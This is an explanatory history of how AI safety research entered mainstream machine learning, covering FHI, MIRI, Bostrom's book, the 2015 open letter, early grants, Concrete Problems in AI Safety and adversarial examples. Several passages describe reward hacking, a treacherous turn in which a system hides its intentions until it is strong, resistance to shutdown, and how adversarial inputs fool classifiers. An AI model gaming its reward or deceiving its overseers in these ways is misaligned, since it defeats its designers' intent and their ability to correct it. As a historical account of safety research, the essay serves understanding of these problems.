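# How AI safety research became mainstream in the late 2010s, and what happened to work on long-term risk

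## What did "AI safety" mean in the early 2010s, and who worked on it?

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. The term now covers problems as different as a driverless car misreading a road sign and a machine escaping human control. In the early 2010s, it referred only to research on the possibility that someone would eventually build machines more intelligent than people, and that those machines would pursue goals their makers never wanted. The main centers for this work were two small institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Few of the researchers who published at machine learning conferences took part.

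People worried about AI long before they founded organisations to work on the problem. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the consequences of automation. It also lists a 1965 paper in which I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people would ever need to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Decades of novels, films and speculative books follow, and organisations devoted to the subject appear only from 2000.

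### How a machine learning model learns

Most of the AI systems in this history use machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that programmers write out. For example, a program can learn to pick out cats in photographs, although nobody can write a rule for doing so, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

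The program, or model, contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it receives a photograph and gives a probability that the picture shows a cat. A loss function then turns the model's error into a single number. One common choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The training procedure uses calculus to find which way to shift each parameter to reduce the loss, then shifts all of them a little in that direction. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size. The procedure repeats these steps with new batches of photographs, often millions of times.

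Reinforcement learning can train a model on tasks that have no list of correct answers. The model (here usually called an agent) takes actions in an environment such as a video game, and a reward function gives it points. Training makes the actions that led to more points more likely.

A loss or reward function is only a stand-in for what the designers want, and training improves a system's score on that stand-in. Soares and Fallenstein, who both worked at MIRI, give an example from 2002. Two engineers used an automatic search procedure to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. This was harmless, but people at MIRI feared the same thing happening with a far more capable system and a far more important goal.

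Deep learning is machine learning with models built from many layers of simple units, each layer working on the output of the one before. The idea was decades old but had long been out of favour. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network in ImageNet, an annual image recognition contest. It got about 15 percent of the test images wrong, compared with about 26 percent for the next best entry. Other researchers had good reasons to follow, since the same basic method soon worked on speech, translation and games, the graphics chips it needed were cheap, and public benchmarks let anyone see whether a new idea helped. Companies were also hiring, and Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013 and the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014.

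### Strategy in Oxford, mathematics in Berkeley

Neither institute grew out of any of this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. Early on, it had three salaried researchers besides its director, according to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by a long-serving member who says it is neither unbiased nor complete. Much of their early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, some of it on a European Union grant. They were united by an interest in what they later called macrostrategy, the study of how actions today affect the long-run future of humanity.

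FHI's focus shifted gradually to AI. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011, with Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind among the speakers. It hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

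Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and by MIRI's own account the institute shifted its focus around 2003 to what he called the Friendly AI problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people interested in existential risk and in clear reasoning.

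By April 2013 the institute had its present name and planned to do less outreach and more mathematics. MIRI (2013) explained that it could not match the public prestige of Oxford and Cambridge, and that essays on strategy depended on assumptions other academics did not share. It expected that any mathematician with the right background could work on a clearly stated problem, whether or not they cared about the cause. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one draft result within hours. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) went further and left most outreach and strategy to FHI and a few others.

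The mathematics was about idealised agents. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda covers six topics, and decision theory is a representative example. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defecting. But the copy must do whatever the program does, so the two can't make different moves. A better theory would account for that logical link, but Soares and Fallenstein did not know how to state one in general, covering cases where the copy runs the same procedure in another programming language or matches the program only 98 percent of the time.

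Soares and Fallenstein used an analogy with chess to explain how this work could help prevent a catastrophe. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do this search, but programmers could use it as the ideal that their shortcuts were supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent system, because testing alone would not show how such a system would behave in situations nobody had foreseen. They conceded that practice often comes before theory, and that the work might turn out to be irrelevant.

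The plan was deliberately agnostic about how advanced AI would arrive, and it hardly mentioned deep learning. That was a gamble, because deep learning was pulling ahead of other techniques. MIRI hedged two years later, when its *New paper* (2016) announced that about half of the institute's research time would go to a second agenda, which assumed that advanced AI would come relatively soon and descend from existing machine learning.

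### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom's book gave the concern its fullest statement. The philosopher Paul Thorn, who reviewed it chapter by chapter, sets out the argument roughly as follows. Barring a global catastrophe, people will eventually build human-level AI, and the step from there to much more capable AI may be short, since the same program can run faster. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a highly intelligent system need not have good values. Yet very different final goals call for similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources (the instrumental convergence thesis). A system whose only goal is to make paperclips would therefore have reason to use up the resources people live on, even without any malice towards them. If one such system got far enough ahead of everybody else,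 nobody could stop it. Good behaviour in the meantime would not prove much, because a weak system could gain by hiding its intentions until it was strong, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Confining the system might fail, so its makers would have to give it the right goals from the start, and nobody knew how to specify them.

Thorn thought Bostrom had made his main case, that there are credible reasons to see a significant risk. The argument is weakest on probabilities, since it needs several steps to hold and Bostrom himself acknowledged how hard it is to say how likely each one is. Thorn also thought the book was too optimistic in one respect, because Bostrom says little about how a machine should decide what counts as evidence.

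Bostrom's book became a bestseller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. But Brundage complained in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas were common.

Most machine learning researchers were dismissive of AI safety. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Sandberg remembers practitioners who doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, and he remembers sneers at several of FHI's other subjects. He was a target of this scorn and gives no numbers, so his account is better evidence of the mood than of how many people shared it. The doubts were understandable, because few mainstream thinkers expected fast progress in AI and a book of philosophical argument gave researchers no experiments to run. Stuart Russell, co-author of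 the standard AI textbook, was an exception. He gave the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in September 2013, and an open letter in January 2015 brought in many more researchers.

### Safety, alignment, ethics

The terms were unsettled then and still are. Near-term problems are harms and failures of AI systems that already exist or are close to use, such as a hiring program that discriminates. Long-term technical safety is technical research meant to keep future systems of human-level or greater ability under control and acting as intended. These labels conflate how soon a harm will come with how capable a system has to be to cause it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes dropping them for that reason, because many experts now expect the critical breakthroughs within a decade, which makes "long-term" an odd description.

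Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses the word in roughly this sense, for agents that behave as the user intends. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had used a stricter definition, under which an aligned system was smarter than humans and reliably pursued beneficial goals. No system that existed then could have met it. A program that helps a fraudster as intended would count as aligned under the 2018 definition but not the 2014 one.

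AI ethics is research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Häggström thinks it differs from AI safety mostly in emphasis, with safety centred on existential risk and ethics on present-day technology, and he accepts that there are grey areas between them. Even well-informed people confuse the terms. Häggström gives the example of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Only months earlier, Aaronson had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing.

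### Why "neglected" was a reason to work on something

The people who came to fund AI safety did not see an empty field as a warning, though most academics do. Their reasons came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It took shape in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and it exchanged ideas with FHI from early on. An early paper by Ord showed that some health programmes in poor countries did many times more good per dollar than others, so a donor who chose carelessly could lose nearly all of the possible benefit.

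*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies the same thinking to careers. It compares problems by their scale, neglectedness and solvability, then asks how well the person suits the work. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that became the field's largest funder, used nearly the same criteria, which it called importance, neglectedness and tractability. It is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Strategic cause selection* still looks for causes that are strong on a combination of such criteria.

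With suitable definitions the three factors multiply:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved per percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources per extra dollar)

The terms on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes a move to define tractability this precisely, as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. That share might be 10 to 100 percent where progress is easy and 1 percent where it is slow. Neglectedness matters because one more researcher adds 10 percent to a field of ten people but only 0.1 percent to a field of a thousand. If the problems are otherwise alike, the newcomer does a hundred times more good in the small field. 80,000 Hours compares this to fruit picking, where the first people to arrive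 take the lowest-hanging fruit.

Soares and Fallenstein applied similar reasoning to the technical work, restricting their agenda to "uncrowded" topics. They considered program verification, the mathematical checking of software, absolutely crucial for reliable systems, but left it out mainly because many people were already studying it.

*Against neglectedness* objects to this reasoning because some problems yield almost nothing until all the pieces are in place, so the first people to work on them find no easy gains. The essay adds that returns can diminish much faster in one field than in another, which a count of the people in each doesn't show, and that even a brief look at the problem is better evidence than the rule of thumb. The first objection has some force for alignment, where half a solution might be worth very little. A field may also be empty because competent people looked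 at it and saw no way to make progress. Neglectedness is a reason to look at a problem more closely, but only weak evidence that work on it will be useful.

The word "neglected" is also ambiguous. A problem can be neglected in absolute terms, meaning that it receives few people, papers or dollars, or in relative terms, meaning that it receives a small share of the attention given to AI, or to AI's risks, as a whole. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, an area might grow from 100 people to 1,000 over some years while the number studying one problem grows from 10 to 30. The problem would then be less neglected in absolute terms, because three times as many people study it, but more neglected in relative terms, because its share of the area's workforce has fallen from 10 percent to 3 percent.

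Whether the number of safety researchers or their share of the field matters more depends on the question. For someone deciding where to work, the fruit-picking argument depends on the number, because a new recruit adds about 3 percent to a group of 30 but 10 percent to a group of 10. The share matters more if the other 970 people are making AI more powerful, because the 30 then have less time to finish. Soares and Fallenstein were referring to this imbalance when they contrasted the large effort going into more capable systems with the small effort going into alignment. The share also depends on the comparison group, since the same 30 researchers might be 3 percent of everyone in AI and half of everyone who studies its risks.

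## How did AI safety become an accepted subject in machine learning?

AI safety became accepted in machine learning mainly between January 2015, when dozens of leading AI researchers signed an open letter supporting it, and December 2017, when papers on it featured prominently at one of the field's main conferences. The subject that researchers accepted was broader than the one FHI and MIRI had been studying. It included driverless cars, job losses and computer security, and researchers could work on most of it without having an opinion about superintelligence.

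Stuart Russell made the older concern harder to dismiss as philosophy. He raised it on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013, a year before Bostrom's book came out. In April 2014 he published an article with Stephen Hawking, the physicist Max Tegmark and others, warning that people might one day be unable to control AI at all. Some deep learning researchers discounted Russell because they associated him with older methods. But he also had an argument that did not depend on superintelligence. Civil engineers have no special term for bridges that stay up, because to them that is what building a bridge means, and Russell wanted AI researchers to think about their systems in the same way. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, repeats this argument in a discussion that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*.

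### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. It held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a three-hour session on each of four themes: the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion (a runaway process of machines improving themselves), and law and ethics. So half of the main sessions were about labour markets, liability and weapons. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky sat on its panel with Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders.

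The organising committee's membership showed that the subject was respectable. It included all three DeepMind founders, Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The organisers barred journalists and let nobody share a speaker's remarks without permission, which presumably made it easier for people to discuss superintelligence without risking their reputations.

The open letter followed on 11 January. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge counted over 70 initial signatories in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Tom Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), signed the letter, as did Bostrom and Yudkowsky. More than 8,000 people had signed by early 2016.

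*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a letter on the Future of Life Institute's site, was easy to sign. It states that AI is progressing steadily, that its potential benefits are huge and that researchers should study how to avoid the pitfalls. It does not mention superintelligence or extinction, so a signature is weak evidence of what someone thought of Bostrom's argument. The letter did change who was associated with that argument, because an AI researcher could now support "safety" alongside the president of the AAAI.

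### The headings of *Research Priorities*

The letter referred readers to a longer document with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which first circulated in January 2015. The first half of the document covers short-term priorities and the second half covers long-term ones.

Russell and his co-authors begin with economics, asking which jobs machines will take over and in what order, whether automation will widen inequality, and which policies might help, from retraining to a basic income. They then turn to law and ethics, including privacy, autonomous weapons and liability. If driverless cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they write, manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths instead of thanks for the lives saved.

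The rest of the short-term half covers computer science under four headings: verification, validity, security and control. The long-term half uses the same four headings.

| Heading | What researchers want to know | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its formal specification? | Proving properties of a driverless car's software | Proving properties of a system that rewrites itself |
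| Validity | Does a system that meets its specification behave well? | A robot vacuum cleaner with a badly chosen goal | A powerful system that has to learn human values |
| Security | Can someone manipulate the system? | Defending it against hackers | Containing a system that may itself be the attacker |
| Control | Can people correct the system once it is running? | Passing control between a car and its driver | Building a system that does not resist being switched off |

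The difference between verification and validity matters most for the later history. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still be harmful, because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to require. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner is required to pick up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it will keep dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again. The designers should have required a clean floor. Nobody can prove that a requirement is the right one, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

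The document also includes MIRI's research. Under long-term validity and verification, Russell and colleagues list decision theory, reasoning about programs that resemble one's own, and the difficulty a system has in proving that its successors are reliable, and they cite Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. These topics come only after several pages on wages, lawsuits and software bugs. Russell and colleagues make a modest case for them, arguing that the chance of human-level AI doesn't have to be high to justify some research, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. They also quote an earlier AAAI panel whose members were mostly sceptical of an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on the behaviour of complex systems.

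Labour, law and security were therefore part of the public agenda from its first month. In its call for grant proposals, the Future of Life Institute described this agenda as a "significant expansion in the definition of the field" of AI, which is close to Russell's point about bridges.

### The first grants

Musk gave FLI $10 million on 15 January 2015 for a research programme. CSER (2015) announced that most of it would pay for technical AI research and the rest for work in economics, law, ethics and policy. According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), Musk said he was acting because leading AI researchers had called safety important. The letter therefore led directly to funding within days.

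Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 winners and about $7 million in planned awards. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein received money to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Other projects had little to do with superintelligence. Michael Webb of Stanford would study the economic effects of AI, Heather Roff would work on human control of weapons, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon would try to make AI systems explain their decisions. Three projects were about learning what people want by watching what they do.

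Dietterich's project, for example, fitted both halves of the agenda. Early AI programs dealt with chess and toy blocks, where the programmer knew everything about the world, and from the 1980s researchers used probabilities to represent gaps in a program's information. Dietterich wanted learning systems to handle things their designers had never thought of, by detecting when they were failing to cope with a new situation. This would be useful both in a driverless car and in a machine far more capable than its makers.

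Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after its staff decided that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. This was the first programme explicitly meant to pay mainstream academics to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy wrote that it wanted applicants to feel that applying had been worth their time, since people who felt badly treated might avoid the subject afterwards. It also wanted variety, because nobody could know which research would matter once AI systems became dangerous. Its staff were pleased that the proposals differed so much from each other and from earlier safety research.

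The grants brought in fewer of the people building the most impressive systems than the funders wanted. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy suspected that the paperwork was part of the reason, because reviewers favoured requests below $100,000 and applicants had to write long proposals for small sums.

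Some of the people involved took on several roles. Dewey, who had helped write *Research Priorities*, also helped FLI run the competition and then became a programme officer at the funder, according to Open Philanthropy's (2017) review of the grant. Dario Amodei, a deep learning researcher who had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, was one of the advisers who read the applications for Open Philanthropy.

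### The White House workshops

In the spring and summer of 2016, the White House held four public workshops on AI. Ariel Conn of FLI watched all of them, and Baum attended one. Conn noticed that researchers often insisted people should talk only about short-term issues, not advanced AI and especially not superintelligence. When the same researchers described their own work, many of the problems they raised were about control, transparency and bias.

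Conn thought this made the argument about timescales rather pointless, since advanced systems would have these problems too. She worked for FLI and was giving her impression, not a count of speakers. Still, her description shows that the letter had settled little. Eighteen months after thousands of people had signed it, a researcher could want safer AI and still find any mention of superintelligence embarrassing.

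### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei had meanwhile moved to Google Brain, Google's deep learning laboratory, and found a way to avoid the embarrassment. On 22 June 2016 his colleague Chris Olah announced their new paper on Google's research blog. Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion of safety risks had been hypothetical and speculative, and that it was time to ground the subject in real machine learning research. Their co-authors were Dan Mané, also of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI, the laboratory that Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in December 2015.

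*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective, they may have the right objective but be unable to check often enough whether the system is meeting it, or the system may do harm because it has learned too little or from the wrong data. The paper illustrates its five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

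The robot's first problem is negative side effects. Suppose it earns points only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because nothing in its reward function concerns vases. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they could not list everything else it might damage. A general penalty might grow with d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the room's current state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. But the robot would then have a reason to stop people from changing the room too. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. However, "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. The choice of distance also matters, since a spinning fan could count as a constant feature of the room or as an endless series of changes.

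Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If it is judged by how much bleach it uses, it can pour the bleach down the drain. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation in economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The paper also includes the accidental radio from Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. It suggests about ten partial remedies. For example, designers could leave a deliberate loophole and shut down a system that exploits it, though a capable enough system might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

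Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when good supervision takes too much time to provide often. An office cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. It could get this right by asking everybody in the office about every object, but that would take up too much of their time. Amodei and his co-authors suggest training agents that see their true reward only some of the time and must find more easily observed signs of it for themselves. As a simple first experiment, they propose revealing the reward in a random 10 percent of episodes and testing whether the agent learns nearly as fast as one that sees it every time.

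A robot also has to try things to learn, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. This problem is called safe exploration, and other researchers had already studied it more than any of the other four problems. Engineers who trained robot helicopters had often solved it by programming a fixed rule, such as climbing whenever the ground is too close. Such a rule works if the engineers know every danger beforehand, which they won't for a system that runs a power grid.

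The last problem is robustness to distributional shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. A cleaning robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office. One standard remedy gives each training example x the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is the distribution of the training data and p\* is the distribution in use. If noisy recordings make up 10 percent of a speech system's training data but 50 percent of the recordings it will receive in use, each noisy training recording gets a weight of 5. The method assumes that the right answer y for a given input stays the same, so that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x). No one can test this assumption without labelled data from the new setting, so the system might fail without anyone noticing. The weights also become unreliable when the two distributions are far apart. Amodei and his co-authors wanted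 systems that could at least detect when a setting was too unfamiliar for them to perform reliably.

### What the paper leaves out, and how people received it

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately leaves out superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues say that people can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They acknowledge FHI and MIRI as part of a "futurist community" whose work had not focused much on modern machine learning. They expect the problems they describe to matter for both short-term and long-term risks.

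*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also leaves out most of what *Research Priorities* has under law and economics. Near the end, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", it lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The authors strongly support work on all six but treat them as separate from accidents. The most influential safety paper of the period therefore had a narrower scope than the open letter, since it did not start from superintelligence or include discrimination among its topics.

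It was not very clear which problems counted as accidents. When Amodei talked to Baum that August, he brought up Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. He considered it a case of distributional shift, because the training data had included too few dark-skinned people and the system should have had low confidence in its label. A fairness researcher could also correctly describe the same failure as discrimination.

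Amodei told Conn's audience that the paper's reception had been better than he expected. Newspapers presented the authors as serious engineers. Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher who had been a vocal critic of long-term worries, said that these were the right people asking the right questions. Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mostly objected to vagueness because they could not see how anyone would work on the problem, but now they could see papers to write. People who worried about superintelligence were fairly positive too. Amodei said that side effects and reward hacking in an extremely powerful system were roughly how one would arrive at Bostrom's scenarios.

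By then Amodei had moved again, to OpenAI, where both newcomers and established researchers were telling him they wanted to work on these topics. OpenAI and DeepMind both built up safety teams from about 2016. In 2017 researchers from the two companies worked together to train agents from human judgements, a direct attempt at scalable oversight. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. After enough of these choices, the agent could do things that the person could recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip. That November a team at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for several problems from the earlier paper, including side effects and safe exploration. Two standard learning algorithms learned to collect the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward was a poor guide to what the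 designers wanted. The team had expected this because neither algorithm had any way to handle the problem, but other researchers could now test their ideas in the same environments.

### Safety at the conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and new subjects usually start in the workshops attached to them. The day after Google's announcement, a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild took place in New York at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the call for papers, *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system which had worked in the past would work on new and possibly hostile inputs, giving driverless cars and surgical assistants as examples. The six organisers, who included Dietterich and two MIRI researchers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial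 in the long run", echoing the open letter.

The workshop ran again in December at Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS). The abstract in NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* is about strengthening reliability engineering for machine learning, while CSER, which co-sponsored the event, counts 29 papers "in AI safety" in its own *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. CSER also says that such workshops embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. Someone interested in surgical robots could have presented a paper there without knowing that one of the sponsors studied human extinction.

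Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI who joined DeepMind's safety researchers, reported on these conferences from year to year. About 6,000 people attended NIPS in 2016. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) classified the sessions on law and on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) as near-term safety, and found that the reliability workshop also covered long-term problems. She picked out six papers from the conference and its workshops as relevant to long-term safety. Most were about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour, and she hoped for more variety.

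FLI held a second large conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists both Altman and Amodei. The participants drew up 23 principles. The opening ones, which 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) reproduces, follow the pattern of 2015. They say that researchers should aim for beneficial intelligence and that funders should support work on its "thorny questions" in computer science, economics, law, ethics and social studies. But the last group of principles deals with longer-term issues and mentions existential risk and superintelligence by name, both of which the 2015 open letter had left out.

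By December 2017, Krakovna's general sense was that near-term safety was mainstream and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". Her report, the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), describes several long-term papers with talks in the main programme. In one of them, a robot treats the reward function its designers wrote only as evidence of what they wanted. If it meets lava, which was absent from its training environment, it considers that its designers might have liked lava, disliked it or not cared, so it avoids the lava to be safe. Krakovna pointed out that the same caution might lead it to avoid gold.

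The reliability workshop also had a successor, Aligned AI, with a more explicit name and a more long-term focus. Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions there to contracts, which also fail to cover every eventuality and which people also exploit, and Ian Goodfellow argued that research on fooling image classifiers was relevant to alignment. The new name is a small sign that the subject had become more accepted, because organisers with long-term concerns had invited people to talk about reliability in 2016 and could use the word "aligned" eighteen months later.

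Krakovna was giving an impression, and she had a stake in the subject. Her judgement also depended heavily on her categories. She listed Kate Crawford's keynote on fairness among her highlights in near-term safety, though *Concrete Problems* had placed fairness outside its scope the year before. Some of the growth in "near-term AI safety" therefore came from observers counting fairness research as part of it. Fairness researchers had not changed subject, and many would not have used the label.

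Some conference workshops soon adopted this wider boundary. Krakovna helped to organise a Safe ML workshop in 2019 at another major conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations. Its stated aim was to bring near-term and long-term researchers together. Krakovna (2019), *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, divides the subject into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness and assurance, and lists fairness under specification alongside reward hacking and side effects. A safety workshop at the AAAI conference that January featured 22 papers. CSER's *SafeAI 2019* reports that the best paper award went to an IBM team for a way of detecting hidden backdoors in neural networks, which belongs to security, another of the "related problems" of 2016.

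In June 2019, Silvia Chiappa and Jan Leike of DeepMind taught a tutorial on AI safety at ICML. A tutorial is a sign of acceptance, because the organisers choose topics that they think the whole field should know about, but this one did not win everyone over. *[ICML 2019] Day 1* (2019), written by an attendee, lists few takeaways except that reinforcement learning is buggy and that people at DeepMind were working hard to stop agents from exploiting badly specified rewards. Such polite indifference was common. By the late 2010s, many researchers thought it reasonable for a few colleagues to study the control of advanced AI, but saw no reason to worry about it themselves.

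### Was the broad framing a strategy?

Some of this acceptance was the result of deliberate effort. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) credits the open letter with success in building support for "the beneficial AI movement". Open Philanthropy wanted to draw in mainstream academics, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) wanted to embed safety in the wider field. These organisations existed because of long-term or catastrophic risks, and they said openly that they were trying to build a field. A broad agenda gave more people a reason to join.

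But the breadth also matched what many of the participants cared about. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thank economists, lawyers and specialists in weapons policy for their help with *Research Priorities*. These people had been working on jobs, liability and drones before FLI existed, though the organisers had chosen whom to invite. Open Philanthropy also had an intellectual reason for breadth, since it did not know which research would turn out to be useful.

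Amodei seems to have acted more from conviction than from tactics. He said he became interested in safety because speech recognisers that worked almost as well as people on clear recordings failed badly on accents and background noise. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, found them thought-provoking and did not rule out their scenarios, but he thought researchers learn fastest when they can test an idea, see which part of it fails and try again. He said this on a podcast run by FLI, where he had little to gain by playing down long-term risk, and he plainly told that audience he disagreed with the existing safety community about method. His later work on learning from human judgements was also the kind of experiment he had called for.

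Amodei's co-authors came to the paper from different starting points. Christiano held one of FLI's grants, and he and Steinhardt had both written informal essays on AI safety that inspired parts of the paper. They and Amodei could agree on practical problems, whatever each of them expected from superintelligence, and so could the wider field. Amodei said in 2016 that he had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on such problems. Few people would object to stopping AI systems from doing things their designers didn't intend, and they could support that work without taking a view on how powerful those systems would become.

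## Why did research on adversarial examples grow so fast?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Research on adversarial examples grew fast mainly because the experiments needed few resources and the results could be summarized in a single score. Most proposed defences also failed soon after publication, so the problem stayed open. Self-driving cars were a motive for the research, though little of it dealt with real vehicles. Worry about superintelligence seems to have played only a small part, and the subject took off in 2013, more than a year before the Puerto Rico conference.

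That year Christian Szegedy and several colleagues took pictures that a leading image classifier labelled correctly and searched for small changes that would make it fail. They reliably found such changes, and in photographs from ImageNet the changes could be too small for a person to see. The same altered picture often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training pictures. So the fault was not limited to one badly trained model, and an attacker could practise on one network and use the results against another.

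This was disappointing because the classifiers did so well on ordinary test pictures that they seemed to have learned what a cat or a bus looks like. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compared them to a Potemkin village, a fake village that looks real only from the usual road.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and his colleagues at Google argued that adversarial examples arose because deep networks behaved too much like linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. Some researchers had guessed nearly the opposite, that the cause was the networks' extreme complexity.

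For example, suppose a linear model gives a cat score to photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so a photograph consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose the model's weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. A score of +3 means a 95 percent probability that the photograph shows a cat, and a score of −3 means a 5 percent probability.

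Someone now changes every number by 0.004, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. They lower the number where the weight is positive and raise it where the weight is negative, so each change lowers the score, on average by 0.004 × 0.01 = 0.00004. Together, 150,000 such changes lower it by 6, from +3 to −3, and the model no longer labels the picture a cat. In a tiny picture of 100 numbers, the same method would lower the score by only 0.004.

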